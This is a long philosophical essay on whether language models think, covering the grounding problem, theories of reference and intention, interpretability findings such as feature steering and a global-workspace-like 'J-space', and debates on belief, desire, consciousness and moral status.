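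The boundary depends on the model as well as the task. Boppana and colleagues could read the answers to recall questions earlier in larger models, and Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written steps in most tests. A stronger model may be able to solve silently a problem that a weaker one must work out in writing, unless the problem needs a longer chain of dependent results than the stronger model's layers can handle.

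## Are the states about the world or only about text?

A model in Lanham and colleagues' experiments calculated that 7.2 per cent of people own at least four televisions, and used the figure to choose its answer. To a reader, the figure is about people and televisions. But the model had encountered only text about them, so perhaps the figure stood only for other words and numbers.

The same doubt applies to internal states, because a state that correlates with cats also correlates with words about cats. Even a state that met all of Harding's criteria would need something more to represent the animals.

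### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how a machine's symbols could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese would find that every definition leads to more words that need defining. This resembles Searle's Chinese room, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Searle was concerned with understanding, while Harnad was concerned only with meaning and hoped to solve the problem.

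Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations, so that "cat" would be linked to stored images of cats and to the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one representation to another. An image in a machine's memory is also a pattern of numbers, and what makes it an image of a cat still has to be explained. The same problem arises for language models, although they compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that a connection to things in the world is the kind of grounding that matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

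The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable and, without knowing any English, learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. She doesn't notice the change during small talk, but then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the signals for "bear" and "stick" with anything outside the messages.

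This argument combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction has not held up well. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore consider an octopus that the islanders never detect. Its messages still seem to mean nothing to it, because it has only the signals and the statistical relations between them. No conversation could settle whether this impression is right, because that depends on what it takes for a signal, or a state inside the octopus, to be about a stick.

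### Two claims about parrots

In a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

The claim that language models model only text is largely right about the first stage of training, in which the data are text and the score depends only on the next token. If the claim is also meant to describe the trained network, it implies that the network has no states that stand for what the text is about. Inferring this from the training task would be what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained only to predict moves, yet it came to use an internal representation of the board.

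However, a list of Othello moves completely determines the position on the board, while no amount of text does the same for what a cat is doing. The Othello result shows that training on sequences can produce states that stand for something other than the tokens, but not that training on ordinary text produces states that stand for cats.

### Information and selection

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through suitable causal links, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information. These conditions are close to Dretske's account of the trained rat, although the causal links may be much longer.

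Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text supplies such links. People write about cats partly because they have seen cats. Word order can also reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". They compare training on text to learning from testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they have heard about it from others, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant hurdle for this view. People often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. The comparison with testimony is also imperfect, because someone who reads about uranium already knows other metals by sight and touch, while a model trained only on text has no such experience. Coelho Mollo and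 Millière acknowledge that such a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends entirely on other people's words.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it. According to the paper, human authors connect their words to the world, and a model can add nothing to that connection, though it can lose some of it by making things up. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept most of this, because they ask whether a model's states are about things, not whether the model achieved this without help. A child's thoughts about uranium, for example, are the child's own even if they all come from a teacher.

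The condition about selection is harder to meet. If most people wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training on text would reward "Sydney". Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training, in which people compare a model's answers. If these raters judge by accuracy and prefer "Canberra", training makes that answer more likely and strengthens whatever internal states help the model to be accurate. Success then depends on facts about Australia as well as on how people write. The model may still give false answers, but these would be misrepresentations, like those of a rat that mistakes a reflection for the light.

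Raters reward answers they believe, so the training seems to select for agreement with the raters. If they all think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model is rewarded for saying "Sydney". This is less of a problem if the raters check the facts, because their agreement then depends on the facts too. Developers can also avoid raters by rewarding a model when its program runs correctly or its sum is right. But success at those tasks depends on computers and numbers, so it offers no obvious way for a state to become about cats.

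The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raises a different objection, that models were already impressive before this later training, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether their states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content and being impressive are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content.

Their account has a stranger consequence. Suppose a model trained only to predict text happened to end up with exactly the same weights as one also trained on raters' feedback. The two models would respond to every prompt in the same way, yet on this account some states would be about the world in one and not in the other. Anyone who doubted Dretske's conclusion about the duplicate rat will doubt this one too.

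More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough to give a network states about the world. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation can be more efficient than storing every description, much as the general method for modular addition was more efficient than storing sums. They cite Othello-GPT as evidence, but expect this to happen only in limited domains, where the text closely follows what it describes.

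### Relations that mirror relations

Another answer relies on structural correspondence, like the match between distances on a map and distances between places. A set of internal states might represent colours if the relations between the states match the relations between the colours. In the simplest case, there is a mapping m from states to colours such that, for any states a, b and c:

if a is closer to b than to c, then m(a) is more like m(b) than like m(c).

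Researchers have found rough matches of this kind. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how people see colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the overall match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations. Along certain directions, the activations for events were ordered by date.

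*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) proposes that such matches could arise because people leave traces in the relations between words when they refer to things, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations. Anders Søgaard has suggested matching the vectors for words with those that a vision system computes for objects. Eichholtz (2023) examines this proposal in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*. A good match would connect the two systems, but the vision system's vectors would still need a connection to the objects.

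Williams argues that a match is not enough, because matches are easy to find. The distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A model's states might also match colours only as a side effect of tracking how people use words like "navy" and "turquoise", because that usage reflects how the colours are related. Patel and Pavlick's rotated colours don't rule this out, since GPT-3 could have fitted the new codes to what it had learned about colour words.

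Williams says a match gives states their content only if the system exploits it. First, the system's later processing must respond to the relations between the states. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they can't represent anything. Second, the system must succeed at its task because the relations between its states match the relations between the things they represent.

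There is some evidence that language models respond to such relations. Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied models that had to name capitals after seeing one example, France and Paris. In certain layers, the models added a vector d to their activations:

activation leading to "Poland" + d → activation leading to "Warsaw"

When the researchers added the same d to an activation that would have led to "China", it made "Beijing" more likely. Often the method only moved the capital higher in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Still, the result suggests that the models use a general relation between countries and capitals as well as separate facts about each.

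It is harder to say whether a model succeeds because its states match the world. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and go on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is still correct if the model's task is to predict what people write, but wrong if its task is to name the capital. Williams looks to the model's training to decide which task it has. Training on text favours the likely answer, while later training on human preferences can favour the true one. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained on human preferences represent the world. So the structural account, like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, depends heavily on what the later training rewarded.

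### Words that already refer

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) defend a quicker answer based on semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this answer in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, but they give a version of its main example. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. But when she repeats it to her teacher, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him.

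Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models get their words in the same way. The models' training text consists of words with a history of meaningful use, unlike marks that ants happen to leave in the sand. The argument assumes that a speaker can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him, which Lucy's case supports well. It also assumes that a language model takes part in a linguistic community in the way reference requires, which is much less certain.

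Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the words a model produces, not to the states that produce them. The name "Peano" on a photocopied page refers to Peano, but nothing inside the photocopier is about him. In Block's terms, the words could have derived content even if the machine's states have no original content.

### The bat in the window

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that even a language model's words have no meaning, because words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and language models have none. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that she was wrong, although her sentence is true if "bat" means a cricket bat. The meaning of her words therefore depended on what she intended.

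They think this applies to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could have had a different meaning. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada, and a speaker has to be following one convention or the other. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke against Mandelkern and Linzen. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention could be very slight, perhaps only an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that they see no clear argument that models lack it.

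Hattangadi and Schoubye also accept implicit intentions as enough, meaning a connection from an internal state that represents something to the words that express it. This connection need not be conscious. They argue that models lack even this, for several reasons. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or proteins, so nothing marks its data as language. And a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

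A word has a fixed vector only at the input. Later layers draw on the surrounding words, so "bat" can have different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. If a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", researchers could try to find out which sense its internal states correspond to. They have already done something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where replacing the activity for Texas changed the model's answer.

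Such a connection could be an implicit intention by Hattangadi and Schoubye's own definition, provided the internal state is about Texas and not just the word "Texas". Their argument therefore can't settle the grounding problem, because it depends on an answer to that problem. They do accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs, whether or not the outputs mean anything.

### Pictures, robots and tools

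Many current models also process images, and some control robots or use software. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary for states to be about the world, and that neither is sufficient. What matters is whether training selects states because they carry information about the world:

| Kind of training | What training rewards | Effect on grounding, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière |
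|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The right next token | Possible in limited domains |
| Comparing answers for accuracy | Answers that raters judge accurate | Can ground states |
| Matching images with captions | The right pairing | Doubtful |
| Attaching a finished language model to a robot | Nothing further in the language model | None |
| Training a model to control a robot | Actions that achieve a goal | Probably strengthens it |

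CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, is an example of the third kind. Its states only need to help it find the right pairs. SayCan is an example of the fourth. When it is told that someone has spilled a drink, its language model divides the cleanup into steps, such as finding a sponge, and the robot carries them out. But the language model's weights stay the same whether or not the robot finds the sponge.

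RT-2 goes further, because its developers trained the model itself to turn images and instructions into movements. A state that tracks the sponge could then persist because it helps the robot pick the sponge up. But if the training rewards only movements that resemble a recorded demonstration, the gap is the same as in predicting text. The gap is smaller if the reward depends on whether the sponge ends up in the robot's hand.

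The same distinction applies to models that use tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt. A model that looks up today's weather has a new source of information, but the search alone does not select any of its states. If developers also train the model on whether its searches led to correct forecasts, training will tend to preserve the states that helped.

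Tools also make it less clear which part of a system represents the world. An agent may attend a meeting on time because a separate file lists it at three, although nothing in the model's weights concerns the meeting. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the content belongs to the model, to another component or to the whole system.

They also suggest that a model's states might be about the world without matching human concepts. A state could track some mixture of cats, photographs of cats and the way people write about cats online, because tracking that mixture helped during training. In that case, neither "cats" nor "the word 'cat'" would correctly describe what the state represents.

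## Is working with representations enough for thinking?

Suppose researchers have settled what a model's states represent, and the model passes every test so far, in that its states carry information about cats, diseases or capitals, it uses that information to work out its answers, and the states can be wrong. It may still not be thinking, any more than a cash register is when it carries a digit. People who think representation isn't enough disagree about what else is needed. Some look at how the representations fit together, and others at the system's goals, its conduct as a whole, or what it is made of.

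### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from an idea common to many theories of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. Someone can memorise the dates of a war without understanding it, because that also requires seeing how one event led to another. They distinguish three kinds of understanding that a language model could have, and propose a mechanism for each:

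| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature, which is a direction in the model's activations | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Particular facts, including changes in them | Learned links between features | Michael Jordan plays basketball |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | A circuit that carries out a general procedure | Modular addition |

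When researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model identified itself as the bridge. The feature responds to "the colored bridge in SF", to descriptions in other languages and to pictures. A feature for bridges or landmarks in general would respond to these too, so the researchers checked that this one became most active only when the input was about the Golden Gate Bridge. Tarng and colleagues described another feature in 2025 that responds to words for eyes in several languages, the colon in ":)" and computer code that draws eyes.

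The network that learned modular addition is an example of the third and highest kind of understanding. It replaced thousands of stored sums with a procedure that covers them all. But a pocket calculator also follows a procedure that covers all its sums, so if that is enough for the highest kind of understanding, the calculator has it too. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network learned its procedure, whereas an engineer designed the calculator's. But that is a difference in history, and the duplicate rat example is a reason to doubt that history alone could matter so much. Beckmann and Queloz mostly use the three kinds to describe how a system handles a particular task, and the kinds are more convincing used that way than as steps towards being a thinker.

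### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann argue in their 2026 paper on polyphony that the ordinary concept of understanding has to change before it fits language models. When a person understands a subject, the same knowledge usually lets them explain it, apply it and notice mistakes. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and recognise a bad rhyme, but it still wrote a bad one. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel, like a layer of the model, reads the notes on a table and adds its own. The notes correspond to the model's activations. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury has to give one verdict. They call such a system "polyphonic", or many-voiced.

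By their definition, a model understands what it is doing when the question activates "sound circuitry" in the right way and that circuitry controls the output. Sound circuitry means internal states and connections that mirror the subject well enough to give reliable answers. Its parts may be crude on their own, like the rough estimate and the last digit that together gave Claude 95.

Their main example comes from the Anthropic study that traced this sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and had to name one more symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances", which a doctor would also ask about. Much of the activity behind this answer passed through features for preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that causes all these symptoms, rather than going directly from the words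 of the prompt to the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fitted a rival diagnosis it had also represented.

A model can also have sound circuitry and still fail. The network that learned taxi routes in Manhattan occasionally gave directions that implied impossible streets, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was far from having recovered the real map. But Queloz and Beckmann report work with Freitas, not yet published, that found an accurate map of Manhattan in the network's activations. On detours and unusually long journeys, the network marked its position on this map too weakly, so noise sometimes activated the wrong junction. If this is right, the network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position on it.

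In other cases, one mechanism overrides another. Language models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples, "vegetations" and "institutions" than an equally valid one with sensible premises. A circuit in the models evaluated the argument's form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to plausibility interfered with it. In a bracket-matching test, researchers raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent by strengthening the model's more reliable mechanisms.

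Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which grows as its circuitry becomes more accurate and general, from its hold, which is how reliably that circuitry controls the output. The distinction is useful, but people could use it to excuse any failure unless someone finds the circuitry.

Queloz and Beckmann also argue for keeping the word "understanding". Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. A score of 95 per cent on a medical test doesn't settle it, because the model may have used shortcuts that fail here. She needs to know whether the model tracks how the disease causes its symptoms, and whether its answer would change if the relevant facts changed. In their view, she is asking whether the model understands the disease, even if she avoids the word.

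This shows that users need to distinguish sound from unsound processing, but not that this distinction separates thinking from not thinking. People also need to know which thermometers to trust, and a calculator's sound circuitry always determines its output, yet neither device thinks.

### States that many tasks can use

A calculator can't do much with its intermediate results. The carry from one column affects only the next column. By contrast, a person who notices that a letter is in Spanish can say so, look for a dictionary or guess where the writer lives. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found states in Claude models that the models can likewise use for many tasks.

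They looked for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, whether or not it does say it. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the activations in the final layer, at that point in the text and later. They then averaged the results over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The final activations determine the probability of each word, so J links each word to a direction in the earlier layer. Averaging matters because, in a single text, a state might lead to a word by accident. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

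Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment in which the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space state for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
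| Give its word for "hello" | *Hola* | *Bonjour* |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |

The first three rows show the same state being used in several tasks. Earlier experiments mostly tested a state in a single task. Yetman had objected to tying representation to one task, because a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city. The state for "Spanish" is a good example of what he had in mind. The last row shows that the model has another way of keeping to the right language, which fits the polyphonic account.

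The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activations. When it is suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. The J-space can also hold thoughts that don't appear in the text. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the states for 9 and then 7 became active.

Gurnee and colleagues chose these states because the model could put them into words, so its ability to report them is expected. They discovered that the model also uses these states when it reasons silently. Their method finds only concepts that match a single token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has replicated some of the results on a model from outside Anthropic.

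If thinking requires information to be available for many purposes, this is the best evidence so far that a language model meets the requirement. It also helps specify the "richness" that Block wanted from an intelligent process but could not define.

### Beliefs, desires and action

Having information available is different from believing or wanting something. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They survey five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including causal efficacy and a history of selection, and find strong evidence that language models meet all five. They are much less sure whether the models have the dispositions to act.

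Someone who wants coffee will go to the kitchen, and if the jar is empty, they will try the shop. The desire explains why they do different things in different circumstances. We could attribute desires to a chatbot only if its outputs were stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think the behaviour of language models in games suggests plans of this kind, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

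The answer may depend on the system. Gilestro holds that a model trained only on text has no goals of its own, while a chatbot behaves as if it had the goals that later training and its instructions impose. A system with tools, memory and the ability to make and revise plans comes closer to pursuing goals independently. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games shows that a model can represent a game without wanting to win it. It keeps track of the board, but its training games consisted of random legal moves, which gave it no reason to prefer winning ones.

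Thinking may not always need desires. A person can follow a proof without wanting anything that the proof would help them get. Requiring dispositions to act seems right for a mind with beliefs and plans, but it may be too strict to apply to every instance of reasoning.

### Judging the whole system

Dennett's approach makes the search for inner beliefs and desires unnecessary. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. A chess computer's next move could in principle be predicted from the physics of its circuits, but nobody could do the calculation. Someone who knows its program can predict the move from how its designers meant it to work. Most opponents instead assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and expect it to make a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts has beliefs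 and desires in the only sense there is.

van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, applies a similar view to language models. We can't observe other people's mental states, but attributing them lets us predict what people will do without knowing the details of their brains. The question about a language model is then when it would be reasonable to treat it in the same way, not whether it has "real" understanding as well.

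The stance would also work for Block's machine. For an hour, the best way to predict its replies would be to suppose that it knows what Aunt Bertha knows. Anyone who finds the machine stupid must therefore deny that a system thinks just because this kind of prediction succeeds. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) offers a way to accept part of Dennett's view. Some everyday mental concepts are "deep", because whether they apply depends on how a system works inside. Others, including belief and desire, are "shallow" and depend much less on inner workings. If "thinking" is a deep concept, a machine could have beliefs in the shallow sense and still not think.

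Shevlin also considers the idea that chatbots only play characters, so that calling one "worried" is like calling Hamlet worried. He points out that role-play usually requires someone to play the role. He prefers to say that language models may have beliefs and desires in a limited sense that comes in degrees.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further, arguing that ChatGPT has the full range of beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the argument, a system that can answer questions and make suggestions must have beliefs and desires.

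Much of their case consists of replies to sceptics. They argue that a model that predicts text may be doing more than that, just as a van Gogh is more than pigment in oil. They also argue that strange mistakes don't show that a model has no mind, because children, who nobody doubts can think, also invent things, give irrelevant answers and cry over imaginary friends.

Both replies answer the objections, but neither shows that the original observation was correct. Anyone who talked to Block's machine would also observe that it understood the question about France. The grandmasters who played Jones observed a brilliant player, and changed their minds when they learned how he chose his moves. Cappelen and Dever can allow that observations are sometimes mistaken. But then evidence about how a machine works inside could overturn an observation, even if they are right that such evidence cannot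 help us discover which mental states a language model has.

### What a missing ingredient would explain

Some sceptics accept everything that a machine does and still say it lacks "real" understanding. Gilestro answers them with Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not suppose more things exist than we need. He argues that real understanding is a legitimate idea only if it makes an empirical or explanatory difference of its own. Bayes' rule, which states how evidence E should change our confidence, makes the point clearer:

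new odds = old odds × P(E | real understanding) / P(E | no real understanding)

If a sceptic defines real understanding so that it makes no observable difference, the fraction is 1 for every E. The new odds then always equal the old odds, so the sceptic's verdict depends entirely on the odds they started with.

Block's machine looks like a counterexample because it says exactly what an intelligent person might say, but evidence other than its replies distinguishes it from a person. It stops replying after an hour, needs an impossible amount of storage, and has no intermediate state for Texas that a researcher could replace with California. If only its replies counted as evidence, the fraction would be 1 and the razor would remove the difference between the machine and the person. Gilestro treats evidence about mechanisms as relevant, so he can agree with Block here. He also defines intelligence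 as flexible success across environments, particularly novel ones, and the machine receives no novel input during its hour.

The razor is therefore a problem for someone who agrees that a machine matches a thinker in both behaviour and inner organisation, denies that it understands, and can't say what the missing understanding would explain. It isn't a problem for psychologism. Simplicity doesn't always favour the machine, either. Beckmann and Queloz describe the view that language models understand nothing as the most parsimonious one, and the razor would favour it if not for what researchers have found inside the models. They reject the view because of those findings.

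### Life, bodies and brains

A sceptic can also say that thinking requires something easy to observe, such as being alive. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* ranks theories of mind by how much they require for something to have a mind. Behaviourism requires the least. Next is the view that a brain's mental properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs. What Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism also requires the right organisation between inputs and outputs. Organicism requires the most, a living organism.

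Pelczar updates Block's machine to separate the middle two. Surgeons replace someone's brain with a computer that looks up the current state of the senses in a vast set of spreadsheets, sends the paired command to the muscles and opens the next sheet. The person behaves exactly as before. If inputs and outputs are all that matter, a person who believed that voles are mammals still believes it after the surgery. Pelczar defends a version of this view. Mainstream functionalists, who he says are the majority, would deny that the spreadsheets have a mind.

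Pelczar gives Block as his example of an organicist. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Block replied that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by electrochemical signals, and that we would be foolish to think this unimportant. This claim is weaker than organicism, since it leaves open whether anything else could be sentient. It also concerns sentience rather than intelligence, and in his 1981 paper Block was willing to call Martians intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from us. The evidence is also limited, because all the systems we are sure about are animals from one planet and share many features besides electrochemical signals.

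Pelczar distinguishes Block's position from the view, which he attributes to Cao, that only biological material can perform all the functions a mind requires. Cao's view is easier to test because it predicts that machines made of other materials will always fall short in something they do or in how they are organised.

Others argue that thinking requires a body. Shevlin quotes Birhane and colleagues (2023), who say that language models lack the "communicatively embodied and relational functionings" that scientific meaning requires. Thinking can't require moving about, since a paralysed person can think. It might require having learned by acting and dealing with others, which is close to requiring that a thinker's states be about the world.

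### Copied signs

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argued in 2025 that copying undermines the evidence for machine consciousness. They define a mimic as a thing whose outward features resemble those of another thing, the model, because observers treat the model's features as a sign of something further. A viceroy butterfly looks like a monarch because birds treat the monarch's pattern as a sign of a foul taste. A consciousness mimic is a machine whose outward features people designed or selected to resemble the signs of consciousness in humans.

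They argue that if we met aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways, we should assume they were conscious, because it would be a strange piece of luck if only humans were. If a machine talks like us because its makers trained it on our talk, we should not make the same assumption. Copying already explains the resemblance, so the resemblance gives little reason to think the machine is conscious.

This argument defeats the inference from outward signs to consciousness, but it doesn't prove that consciousness is absent. An actor who cries on cue may also be sad. The argument also doesn't depend on what the machine is made of. Pelczar classes Schwitzgebel and Pober as mainstream functionalists about consciousness.

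The argument also applies to thinking, but with less force. A machine can copy expressions of pain without having any process that resembles pain, but it can't solve new problems without some process for finding the answers, even if it copied the style in which it presents them. Copying can also be a way of learning. Gilestro describes bumblebees that watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When tested alone, the bees rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen move.

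The argument largely doesn't apply to evidence about mechanisms. Training rewarded Claude's outputs, not having an internal state for preeclampsia that looks like a doctor's thought. That state probably developed because it helped Claude produce good outputs.

The J-space is a harder case because it consists of dispositions to say words, which the model learned from people. When Claude was told to suppress a thought and failed, the state for "damn" became active. That might be a reaction to failure, or a trace of how people write about failing. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and states for words such as "honest" became active. Training a model on what it would say can therefore change its inner states. If developers began to select inner states for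 their resemblance to human ones, those states would also become copied signs, and therefore weaker evidence.

### Consciousness and moral status

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the J-space by contrasting an image that comes to mind, which you can describe and use in reasoning, with the brain processes that adjust your posture as you read. Philosophers call this availability for description and reasoning access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found a counterpart of access consciousness in language models, and take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

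Whether the finding bears on experience depends on which theory of consciousness one accepts. According to the global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, the brain has many specialised processes, and we become conscious of something when it enters a workspace that they all share. They say that consciousness is this and "nothing more, nothing less", so for them the J-space is directly relevant. But Dehaene and colleagues also list differences between the brain and the model. In the brain, signals circulate and keep a thought active, which hardly happens in the model. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of past episodes. Someone who rejects the theory could accept all the experimental results and conclude nothing about experience.

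Moral status is a further question. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that we harm someone by frustrating their desires. On that view, a machine with desires might be harmed, although they add that consciousness may also be required. Representations alone would not be enough, so changing a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board would not wrong it. Gilestro leaves consciousness and moral status out of his argument, and notes that one can call a corporation intelligent without supposing that it feels anything.
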